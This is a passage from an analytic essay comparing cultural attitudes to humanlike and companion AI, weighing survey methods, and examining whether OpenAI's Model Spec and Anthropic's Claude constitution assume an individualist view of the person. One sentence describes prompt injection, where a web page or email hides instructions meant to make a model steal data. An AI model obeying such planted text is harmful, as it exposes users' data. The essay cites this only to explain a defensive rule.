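Several problems, most obviously translation, affect nearly all of this research, including the studies of how close and how humanlike people want AI to be. In the World Values Survey, no respondent in Morocco or Singapore said they had never heard of AI, and Flanders and Nungsari suspect that such a result may reflect the questionnaire more than universal familiarity. Karpus and colleagues checked for errors by translating key passages of their Japanese instructions back into English, but this method can miss connotations. For example, a word for "connection" might suggest affection in one language and a working link in another.

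People also use rating scales differently. Vignoles and colleagues had to correct for a tendency to agree, and some populations also avoid extreme answers. Ge and colleagues' main result is less open to this objection, because Chinese respondents gave lower ratings than Americans for control and higher ones for connection on the same five-point scale. A general habit of marking high or low couldn't produce both. Karpus and colleagues checked their emotion ratings for this problem and found that Japanese players reported strong feelings as readily as Americans after both sides had cooperated.

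Researchers can avoid ratings by asking people to choose between options. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia repeatedly chose between two AI systems with different traits. Researchers who use ratings can test statistically whether a scale works the same way in each country, but many don't. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a comparison of Germans and Serbs, found more positive attitudes to AI in Germany. It includes a warning to treat the difference with caution because nobody had run that test.

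Survey answers are also hard to compare across countries because people judge themselves against those around them. Someone in Beijing who calls control over AI "very important" may mean that she cares about it more than most people she knows. If people everywhere do this, national averages will look alike even when the countries differ. More concrete questions reduce this problem. For example, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey in Switzerland, distinguished four levels of human control: humans decide alone, humans decide with AI assistance, the AI decides but humans can intervene, or the AI decides alone.

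Online samples rarely match the populations they represent, or one another. Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents were 32 years old on average and 70% were men, while their European American respondents were 40 on average and 46% were men. In Zhao and colleagues' last study, 92% of the Chinese participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57% of the Americans. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured, and it can't show how people missing from the sample, such as farmers in Gansu, would have answered.

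Even a real difference between countries may have causes other than differing concepts of the person. Films may be one cause, as Yam and colleagues suggested for robots. Ge and colleagues treat *Sayonara*, a Japanese film in which an android reads poems to a dying woman, as an expression of a particular idea of the self, but such films may also shape attitudes. Economic history may be another cause. Lundgren and Tallberg think the promise of growth may explain why people in China and India prioritise safety over innovation less than people elsewhere do.

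Attitudes to AI can also change faster than a culture's idea of the person probably does. The Swiss survey found that acceptance of AI fell after the boom in generative AI. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people in Japan and the United States have had a lot of contact with AI since then.

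## Do cultures differ in how close and how humanlike they want AI to be?

Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey were far more likely than European Americans to want an AI with feelings. This suggests that cultures differ a lot in how close and how humanlike they want AI to be, but wanting closeness is separate from wanting human likeness. A person may confide in a chatbot every night because it isn't human, or like one that has a name and makes jokes but never tell it anything private. People can also approve of others' attachments to AI without wanting one themselves, so results depend heavily on which question researchers ask.

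### Talking to a chatbot or a friend

*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies comparing people of East Asian and European background. The first surveyed 675 university students in Canada, and the second surveyed 360 American, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults. Participants imagined a conversation with a chatbot and said how much they would enjoy it. They also said how they would feel about someone else forming a bond with a chatbot.

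*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports that East Asian participants were generally more favourable towards people forming social connections with chatbots. In the student study, those of East Asian background were less uncomfortable than those of European background with the idea of other people bonding with a chatbot. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults viewed conversations between people and chatbots more positively than Americans did.

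Both groups of students still expected to enjoy talking to a friend far more than to a chatbot. Folk and colleagues express this gap as an effect size called *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread). Psychologists often call a *d* of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. The gap was 1.60 among students of East Asian background and 2.85 among those of European background. So the East Asian students were less put off by the chatbot, but far from treating it as a substitute for a friend. Both figures also depend on how much the students in each group agreed with one another, because less spread makes *d* larger.

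Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot more than those born in Canada did. This fits the idea that people absorb attitudes to machines from the culture they grow up in, but it also fits simpler explanations. Social chatbots have millions of users in East Asia, so students who grew up there may be more used to them. Students who have moved abroad may also have fewer friends nearby.

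### Animism and anthropomorphism

Folk and colleagues think much of the difference comes from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feeling or intention to nonhuman things. Chinese adults anthropomorphised technology the most, followed by Japanese adults and then Americans. The researchers say this fits the idea that cultures with historically animistic religions are more likely to humanise robots.

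Their other results fit that idea poorly. The two groups of students in Canada differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in animism. In the second study, the Chinese adults scored highest on animism, not the Japanese, and Shinto can't explain that. A theory about East Asian religion in general could cover China, but it would still have to explain why the students' animism scores were so similar. Techno-animism is therefore a doubtful explanation of attitudes to chatbots, as it already was for robots in Japan.

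Japanese and American adults also gave similar answers on one of the more careful measures, which was how much less they approved of bonding with a chatbot than with a human. This measure uses each person's view of human bonds as a baseline, so it removes some of the effect of people's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

To test whether anthropomorphism could account for the cultural gap, Folk and colleagues used a mediation analysis. This kind of analysis splits the gap between two groups into two parts:

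total gap = direct part + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much more one group anthropomorphises technology than the other, and *b* is how much more favourable people are to chatbots for each extra point of anthropomorphism, compared with others in the same group. As an invented example, suppose one group scores 1 point higher on anthropomorphism, and each point goes with 0.3 more points of expected enjoyment. Then anthropomorphism accounts for 0.3 points of the gap in enjoyment, and the direct part is the rest.

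In the analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for part of the gap. But the result would be the same if enjoying chatbots led people to see them as more human. A third factor, such as experience with chatbots, could also raise both. Folk and colleagues found that experience did not fully explain the differences, but they could not rule out factors they hadn't measured. A better test would be to make a chatbot more humanlike and see whether people warm to it.

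### Making a chatbot more humanlike

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) reported such a test in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first ran a preliminary study in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for about four or five minutes, mostly about food and cooking. Participants then rated the model from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

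The ten countries fell into two clusters. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. The researchers noticed this grouping only after seeing the scores, and each country apart from the United States had only 100 participants. Still, the grouping fits poorly with the expectation that East Asians see AI as more human than Westerners do. Folk and colleagues measured a general tendency to humanise technology rather than reactions to one chatbot, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Folk and colleagues' highest scores also came from China, which the experiment left out because the researchers could not use the model there.

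In the ten countries, 76% of participants wanted to talk in future to an AI that was more humanlike than the one they had just used. This preference was stronger in countries that were culturally further from the United States. When people explained in their own words why the chatbot had or hadn't seemed human, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers and the human coders who checked its work often disagreed with each other. Still, they suggest that many people who ask for a more humanlike AI want better conversation, and not necessarily an AI that feels anything.

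For the main experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They created four versions of the chatbot by independently varying how humanlike and how warm it was. The humanlike versions had a local first name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machine-like versions had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The warm versions showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

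The design worked, though modestly. People rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25). The chatbot wrote more too, which may explain part of this increase.

Making the AI more humanlike did not increase trust. Participants received 100 points that were worth money and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI chose how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. This is good evidence that a name and some warmth do not make people hand over money to an AI, particularly since participants had heard that it would try to maximise its own points. It is weaker evidence about trust in an adviser, because a woman might refuse to bet on a chatbot's generosity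 and still follow its advice about her parents.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues single out Brazil and Japan, where humanlike design had opposite effects. In Brazil, it made people keener to use the AI again, more engaged in the conversation and more inclined to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, people who used the version with humanlike presentation but no added warmth were less keen to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting.

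This striking contrast may not replicate. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 or more within a country, while the overall effect on the number of messages was 0.25. The researchers also compared three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect, about five of these would still look statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any country.

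Even if the Japanese result holds up, its cause is unclear. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines expect more of them and are quicker to notice something inauthentic. The result may instead reflect norms of politeness. Japanese marks politeness in its grammar, so a stranger that chats casually but shows no warmth might seem rude. This would explain why the reaction appeared with that version of the chatbot in particular. If so, a developer would need to fix the chatbot's manners, which is a much smaller job than deciding how human an AI in Japan should be.

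The experiment also weakens the causal reading of Folk and colleagues' mediation analysis. If seeing a chatbot as more human generally made people warm to it, the Japanese participants should have liked the humanlike presentation more, or at least no less. Anthropomorphism may lead to warmth in some settings, but the effect apparently also depends on what makes the chatbot seem human.

### How many people already confide in AI?

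The widest survey of emotional reliance on AI is the Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say in AI development. Its report, *How the World Lives with AI*, covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in about 70 countries. In the 2025 figures, 67% said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month, 43% weekly and 15% daily.

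While 54% thought AI companions were acceptable for lonely people, only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would consider one for themselves. People were much stricter about children. About 87% worried that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% supported actively discouraging such attachments. Yet 54.5% of parents used AI companions themselves, compared with 42.2% of other adults. Restrictions on companion chatbots for children would probably have support in many countries, including some where adults are happy to use the chatbots themselves.

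These figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, which recruit people through Prolific, a website for online research studies, to take part in discussions lasting 15 minutes to an hour. People who sign up are likely to be more comfortable with chatbots than their neighbours are. One of the project's own researchers has shown that the sample is far from globally representative, although the project had earlier described it that way.

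Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, scores a survey by comparing its sample with the world's population:

index = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Each *i* is a group defined by country, gender and age, such as Kenyan women in one age band. *pᵢ* is the group's share of the sample, and *qᵢ* is its share of the world's population. A perfect match scores 1. The seven rounds averaged 0.34, whereas the best possible sample of 1,000 people would score about 0.79. The samples had almost the right balance of men and women but far too few rural people.

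Researchers can give extra weight to answers from groups with too few people, but the results then depend heavily on a few respondents. Hadfield calculates that after such weighting, a typical round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a well-drawn sample of 189. That alone gives a figure like 67% a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Weighting also can't supply the views of people who are missing altogether, or correct for differences in opinion between Prolific users in Nairobi and Kenyans who are never online.

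The regional comparisons are even less reliable. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that views of AI's effect on personal relationships varied more than answers to any other question, with agreement ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. It concludes that this variation "proves" that universal, top-down governance of AI will fail. The survey had about 1,058 participants in 70 countries. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a proportional sample of that size would include around ten Central Asians. If two or three of them had answered differently, the regional figure would have moved by 20 or 30 percentage points.

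Other surveys give very different figures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) describes a survey of 750 people in the UK, which found that nearly one in twenty rely on AI for emotional support. In China, the Tencent Research Institute surveyed people aged 18 to 40, and more than 70% of users reported an emotional connection with AI companions, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Tencent sells AI products, so it has an interest in that result. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) reports how many people in seven Western countries said they had used a chatbot for emotional support, and its British figure is about twelve times the Bennett School's.

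| Source | People surveyed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Online participants in about 70 countries | 67% use AI for emotional support at least monthly |
| UTS, on Tencent's survey | People aged 18–40 in China | More than 70% of users feel an emotional connection with AI companions |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 312 people in the UK | 59% have used a chatbot for emotional support |
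| Bennett School | 750 people in the UK | Nearly 5% rely on AI for emotional support |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 585 people in the US | 31.5% have used a chatbot for emotional support |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | 27% have significant emotional or social interactions with AI |

The two British figures differ from each other far more than most countries do within any one survey. Much of this difference must come from the wording, since someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam has used it for emotional support but doesn't rely on it. Anyone who compared Tencent's Chinese figure with the Bennett School's British one could mistake what is mainly a difference between questionnaires for an enormous cultural gap.

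### Differences within Europe

Amat-Lefort and colleagues avoid that problem by asking the same questions everywhere. In November 2025 they surveyed 4,641 people through an online panel. Those who had used a chatbot for emotional support rated its benefits and how much they trusted it, including with private information, on scales from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows the share of each sample aged 25 to 34, the age group with the most users.

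| Country | Have used AI for emotional support | Benefits, rated by users | Trust and privacy, rated by users | Sample aged 25–34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 59.0% | 4.39 | 4.30 | 45% |
| Spain | 49.0% | 3.91 | 3.60 | 18% |
| United States | 31.5% | 4.24 | 4.14 | 13% |
| Italy | 29.2% | 3.89 | 3.63 | 13% |
| Germany | 24.6% | 3.87 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Netherlands | 20.8% | 3.75 | 3.49 | 9% |
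| France | 20.2% | 3.95 | 3.67 | 12% |

Britain and France are neighbours with similar incomes, and both are supposed to be Western and individualist, yet using AI for emotional support was almost three times as common in the British sample. The last column shows, though, that much of the gap comes from differences in age between the samples. Nearly half the British participants were aged 25 to 34, compared with about one in eight of the French. If the British sample had the French mix of ages, and Britons of each age answered as they did, about 38% would have used AI this way, and the gap would shrink by more than half. The Spanish figure needs similar caution, since only 6% of the Spanish sample were 65 or over, compared with 22% of the French.

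A real difference between Britain and France probably remains. Among participants aged 25 to 34, 84% of the British and 53% of the French had used AI in this way. Differences in income, religion or some other feature of the samples may also explain part of this gap. The survey was not designed to estimate national rates, so its 59% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of Britons who confide in chatbots.

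Wider use of AI for comfort did not always come with a higher opinion of it. American users were nearly as enthusiastic as British users, although use was only about half as common in the American sample. Spanish users rated the benefits about the same as French users did, although far more of the Spanish participants had tried it. Adoption figures alone are therefore a poor measure of how close people want AI to be.

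After adjusting for age, religion, education, social status and other characteristics, Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that British and American users were still more positive than users in continental Europe. Country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in their ratings. This small share doesn't show that demographic characteristics are the main cause of the differences, although the researchers infer that they are. Most of the variation could lie between people of the same age, faith and income who feel differently about chatbots. Whatever the cause, a user's country predicts very little about how they regard a chatbot.

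The remaining gap between English-speaking and continental users has several possible explanations, few of which involve concepts of the person. Amat-Lefort and colleagues mention long waits for mental health care in Britain and differences in how much shame people attach to seeking help. They also note that chatbots may work better in English, and other research has found that models writing in other languages use unnatural words and sentence structures. If so, some of the apparent cultural reserve among Dutch and Italian users might disappear if chatbots worked better in their languages.

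The pattern is also unexpected under the theory of independent and interdependent selves. Americans are that theory's standard example of independent people, yet American users were among the most positive about seeking emotional support from AI. All seven countries are Western, so the survey can't compare Europeans with East Asians, but it suggests that people with independent selves don't necessarily avoid closeness with AI.

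Another unexpected result is that religious users rated AI support more favourably than users with no religion, and Christians and Muslims did not differ significantly. If Christianity made Westerners warier of machines, as Yam and colleagues proposed, Christians might be expected to be warier than people without a religion. The theory could still hold if Christianity shaped the whole culture, including its atheists, but that version is much harder to test.

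### Close because it isn't human

Users in the seven-country survey turned to AI more often for emotional support than for company. About 49% wanted help with stress or anxiety, 41% wanted to work through their emotions and 30% wanted support with relationships, while 18% used AI for company when they were lonely. Curiosity was part of the reason for 45%. When users shared a recent message they had sent, the main personal topics were stress, conflict in relationships, family and caring, loneliness, and trauma or mental health. The mix was similar in every country.

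Users most valued having support that was available at any hour and cost little. They rated being able to express feelings without fear of human judgment almost as highly, at 4.10 out of 5. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that people seek out chatbots partly because chatbots are not human. Tencent's survey suggests the same in China, where 56% of respondents turned to AI about things that were "difficult to talk about" and only 14% preferred to confide in a person. The visitor who wept at the android ASUNA's gaze felt close to a machine for a similar reason.

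This suggests that a more humanlike AI may not always be a more intimate one, although people usually assume it is. A chatbot that sighs, teases and expresses opinions about its users may please someone who wants company, but it could drive away someone who confides in chatbots because they can't be shocked. Both kinds of user exist in every country surveyed, so developers will learn more from a user's purpose than from their nationality.

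It also affects what an AI should say about itself. After chatting with GPT-4o about food, 75% of participants in the ten-country study rated it as at least somewhat conscious, even though its instructions stopped it from claiming to have emotions or a body. People can apparently get that impression from good conversation without any false claim, at least once a questionnaire raises the subject. So a developer who wants to be honest can't rely on the chatbot keeping quiet about feelings. If the 24-year-old woman with the job offer has come to believe over several months that her chatbot cares about her, the chatbot may have to correct that belief even though it never claimed to care.

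A chatbot's honesty about whether it cares need not end a user's relationship with it. In the Global Dialogues, one person in five said they would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it wasn't "genuine". These users would still get the support they came for after a truthful answer. The truth may hurt others, and a survey of how many people like humanlike AI can't settle whether the chatbot should spare them.

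## Do the documents that govern AI behaviour assume one kind of person?

Surveys can't settle whether a chatbot should spare the feelings of a user who asks if it cares about her, so its developer has to decide. A few developers publish these decisions, and governments have begun to write rules for companion chatbots. If these documents are based on a single concept of the person, users who hold another may find the chatbot's advice cold or meddling and not know why.

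A document assumes a view of the person if its rules make sense on that view and someone with another view would have written them differently. The second condition matters more. A rule that parents have no say in the advice their adult daughter receives would reveal a lot about the view of the person behind it, whereas a ban on helping people make biological weapons reveals nothing, because Mill, Mencius and Gyekye would all have supported it.

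The test can show whether a rule fits a tradition's view of the person, but not why someone wrote it, since a lawyer worried about lawsuits and a philosopher who admires Mill might draft the same sentence. It also has to compare rules with what thinkers in each tradition wrote. Mill held that people have obligations to those who rely on them, and Confucius expected dissent from sons and ministers, so concern for others doesn't prove that a rule takes a relational view, nor does room for dissent prove that it takes an individualist one.

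### Whose wishes count in the Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had left the "red line" principles unchanged and kept the order of authority essentially the same.

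In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that order starts with "root" rules that nobody can override in a conversation. Further instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by those of the developer who has built a product on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and the model can drop them when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Text that a user quotes has no authority.

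Suppose the 24-year-old woman with the job offer pastes in a message from her mother that ends "tell her to stay". The chatbot can treat the message as information about what her mother wants, but shouldn't take the last sentence as an order. OpenAI has this rule for security, because a web page or an email may contain hidden instructions to steal data. Confucians could accept the rule too, since a minister doesn't obey every letter he receives.

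OpenAI's chain of command ranks people by their connection to the product, according to who made the model, who built the app and who is typing. Ranked authority may look Confucian, but this ranking gives no place to family roles, such as being the user's mother. OpenAI also defends the ranking in individualist terms. In a 2026 explanation of the Spec, it wrote that it wants models to follow the chain of command because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

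The Spec also gives some weight to people outside the ranking. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties when interpreting an instruction. In the new version, care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. Mill could have accepted both rules, but Menkiti would probably have wanted the chatbot to begin with what the woman owes her family. The Spec allows an Ubuntu-minded answer but doesn't require one.

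The 2025 version also says that when the model has no other information about a user, it should assume the user has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", with a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity.

OpenAI listed "self-actualisation", a term the American psychologist Abraham Maslow popularised for fulfilling one's potential, next to kindness. Kant and Gyekye both thought that people have a duty to develop their abilities, so the term need not imply individualism, even though it sounds like the most individualist word in the document. A Confucian would notice the lack of anything between the self and humanity at large, such as a wish to be a good daughter.

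The "average" human being is a bigger difficulty. In Ge and colleagues' survey, most Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings and most European Americans didn't. On a question like that, a model that relies on any average will be wrong about many of its users.

### Warning without deciding

Mowshowitz quotes at length a passage from the new Spec on what to do when a user's request may not match her deeper aims. OpenAI wants the model to do more than follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, for instance before she sends an angry email. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be substituting its judgment for hers. It must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made.

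This is very close to Mill's position on warning adults, and a Confucian might write nearly the same rule for a friend.

The two chatbots would still give different reasons why the user's parents matter. The standard in the passage from the Spec is what she would want after thinking about it, so a chatbot following it can raise her parents' needs as a consequence she has overlooked, or as one of her own deeper commitments. If she reflects and finds that she has no such commitment, that argument no longer applies. A Confucian would think she owed them care anyway. The Confucian chatbot, unlike the other, would therefore tell her that she was wrong, though both might then drop the subject.

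OpenAI's comparison of the model to an employee also fits both traditions. In the 2025 version, the model should act like a "conscientious employee", who may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests but respects the user's final decision. A good Confucian minister does much the same, although, unlike the model, he can resign.

The clearest disagreement with Confucian ethics concerns moral criticism. In 2025 OpenAI barred its model from acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality". One example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply helpful context without "imposing a subjective moral judgment". Under JeeLoo Liu's third principle for Confucian robots, the model might have to refuse, and Zhu and his co-authors would expect it to at least mention the harm to smokers.

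Mill wanted franker criticism than this, and the reticence more closely resembles that of the neutral assistant Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketched. OpenAI also has a reason for it that doesn't depend on any concept of the person. The 2025 version warns against avoiding or censoring topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could influence a whole society, whereas a friend who disapproves of tobacco influences only a few people. A Confucian who distrusted powerful companies might agree that OpenAI should keep its moral opinions to itself.

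A newer default better accommodates relational views of the person. Newsroom America reports that care now includes following relevant social and professional norms. If the woman's family expects its members to discuss a job at home before accepting it, that norm seems relevant, and a chatbot could reasonably ask whether she has done so. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Where the user can change the rule, the chatbot follows the family's norm only until the woman tells it to stop.

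An individualist would want her to have that power. So would some relational thinkers, because a woman whose family mistreats her needs access to advice that doesn't defer to them. Gyekye could accept the arrangement more easily than Menkiti, who thinks the community's norms don't depend on each member's permission.

### Family ties before and after eighteen

OpenAI is less individualist about intimacy than its language about autonomy suggests. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Spec in October 2025. The section is meant to support people's connection to the wider world, even if they see the AI as a kind of companion. It discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the AI, and gives examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

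OpenAI made this a root rule, so users can't switch it off. That is surprising in a document that otherwise gives users as much choice as possible. A strict follower of Mill would have made the rule a default, which adults could switch off to experiment with closeness to a chatbot. Metz or Bell and Wang would have accepted a root rule, since they think relationships between people are worth protecting for their own sake.

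"Respect real-world ties" also has an individualist defence, based on Mill's distrust of sellers who profit from excess. The 2025 Spec contains another root rule against this kind of self-interest, which forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and the recommended reply is that the free plan may still serve them well. Read alongside that rule, "Respect real-world ties" could be a safeguard against the company itself.

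The wording of the release notes doesn't clearly favour either explanation. They describe what users lose through isolation, which also worries individualists. A writer guided by Ubuntu would probably have added that other people need the user. The chatbot might behave similarly with or without that addition, but it would be more likely to ask the user how her brother's exam went if the addition were included.

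OpenAI gives parents a clear role only when the user is a teenager. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage the involvement of parents, guardians and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. OpenAI's four commitments to teenagers include encouraging offline relationships and treating teenagers as neither children nor adults. In August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for them.

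Mill drew the same line between children and adults. A Confucian would have drawn it elsewhere or not at all, because a daughter's duties to her parents don't end at eighteen and in some ways grow as they age. By the test, this is some of the best evidence that the Spec assumes an individualist view. It isn't conclusive, because Chinese law also makes people adults at eighteen, and a Chinese company might well have written special rules for the same age group.

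One odd example in the 2025 Spec shows that OpenAI considered users who are with their families. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The recommended reply avoids a plain no and talks about the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. Kant would have disliked this evasion, and a Confucian might ask why a parent's wishes matter here but have no standing when a grown daughter asks the chatbot about emigrating.

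### From "the assistant" to "GPT"

The documents' descriptions of the AI itself are weaker evidence of the kind of person they assume. In 2025 OpenAI described its AI as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". That description suits an individualist who wants to stay in control, but Bell and Wang also want AI to remain a tool.

The new Spec calls the model "GPT" where earlier versions called it "the assistant". A role ethicist would notice the change, because "assistant" names a role with duties and "GPT" names a product. OpenAI may simply have found "assistant" too narrow for systems that now carry out long tasks by themselves. The Spec still requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. If the woman asks whether it cares about her, that rule favours an honest answer that includes the uncertainty. Individualist, Confucian and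 Ubuntu writers would all forbid it to deceive her, so the rule is compatible with all three views.

Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI's removal of whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", along with references to kindness. OpenAI described this as deleting guidance on style, and he replies, rightly, that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. But the removal didn't make the document less Confucian. Mencius attacked the rival philosopher Mozi for teaching people to care for everyone equally, which he thought amounted to denying one's own father. Love of humanity in general is closer to a universal ideal that some individualists share.

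OpenAI now wants the model's style to adapt to what people prefer. Letting each user choose between a warm chatbot and a reserved one is an individualist solution. It is also sensible, because in surveys a user's country predicted very little about how they regarded a chatbot.

### Claude's constitution, as others describe it

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. This account relies on reports and commentary rather than the constitution's own text. Those sources are enough to establish which topics it covers and how it ranks people, but they are limited evidence of whether it assumes one kind of person, because that often depends on exact wording.

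Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the constitution as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. In it, Anthropic explains the reasons for its values and hopes that Claude will adopt them. Rozenshtein (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a ranking with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then the people who use it. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. InfoQ (2026) adds that Claude must prioritise human oversight and follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice, unless those guidelines conflict with the constitution.

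This ranking, like OpenAI's, gives people authority for making, deploying or using the model, not for being a user's parent or village elder. So the two companies' documents make broadly similar assumptions about deference.

The documents differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. An emphasis on character need not be a move towards Confucius, even if he is read as a virtue ethicist. Aristotle was one too, and a document can describe a good character without taking a position on whether relationships make people who they are.

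An emphasis on character may also make cultural assumptions harder to find. Outsiders can read a developer's rule about parents and object to it. But if the developer instead asks a model to be wise and caring, the model's idea of a caring answer about parents may come from its training texts or from the people who rated its replies. The document could then be culturally neutral while the model is not, and researchers would have to measure the model's values to find out.

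The personality that Anthropic describes struck Rozenshtein most. An AI with a settled personality is easier to compare to a friend than to a tool, and friendship is the most equal of the five Confucian relationships. The ranking limits this comparison, because a friend doesn't normally answer to a company. Claude's position, as these reports describe it, is closer to that of the nanny in Earp and colleagues' example, whose employer sets the limits of her care for the child.

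An episode of Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed whether the constitution's values are too Western. The ranking and the emphasis on oversight can't settle this, because people with different ideas of the person could all want a powerful AI to stay under human control. The best evidence would be what the constitution asks Claude to do when a user's wishes conflict with her family's, and none of these reports covers that.

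### Should a document treat an AI as something like a person?

In the second of two posts in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, writing for the Integrity Institute, which studies the harms of online platforms, object that Anthropic presents an AI system as something close to a person. They worry about the harms of humanising it and about writing its "consciousness" and "wellbeing" into a governing document, especially as such systems begin to act on their own. They also think the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend tying them to human rights law.

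A preliminary study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gives some support to the worry about humanising. Most participants rated a chatbot as at least somewhat conscious after a short conversation. A developer that discusses its model's wellbeing in an official document may strengthen that impression. The developer may also profit, since users could be slower to cancel a subscription to something they think might suffer.

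The same finding limits the objection, because a constitution played no part in making that chatbot seem conscious to people. Removing the word "wellbeing" wouldn't change how Claude sounds in conversation. Anthropic also hasn't declared Claude a person; BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* describes the document as addressing the *possibility* of AI consciousness and moral status. Someone can take that possibility seriously for the AI's sake and still want Claude to tell users plainly that nobody knows whether it feels anything.

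A focus on consciousness does assume that moral status depends on what happens inside a being. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would reject this assumption, but it isn't peculiarly Western, because Metz's Ubuntu theory also holds that a being must have emotions to be a subject of friendly relationships. The focus on consciousness is also little evidence of how a company views users, since the company could be right about what Claude is and still have too narrow a view of the person talking to it.

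### Is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights Western?

Wimmer and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as anchors for AI behaviour. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues made a similar recommendation in the first post of the series, *Examining Constitutional AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have already gone some way towards this. OpenAI's red lines begin with the statement that human safety and human rights are paramount, and Anthropic's 2023 list of principles for Claude drew partly on the Declaration. If the Declaration is Western, basing an AI's behaviour on it could make that behaviour more individualist.

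In 1947, while the United Nations was still drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association asked how such a declaration could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote on it. South Africa, one of the four African member states in 1948, was introducing apartheid and abstained.

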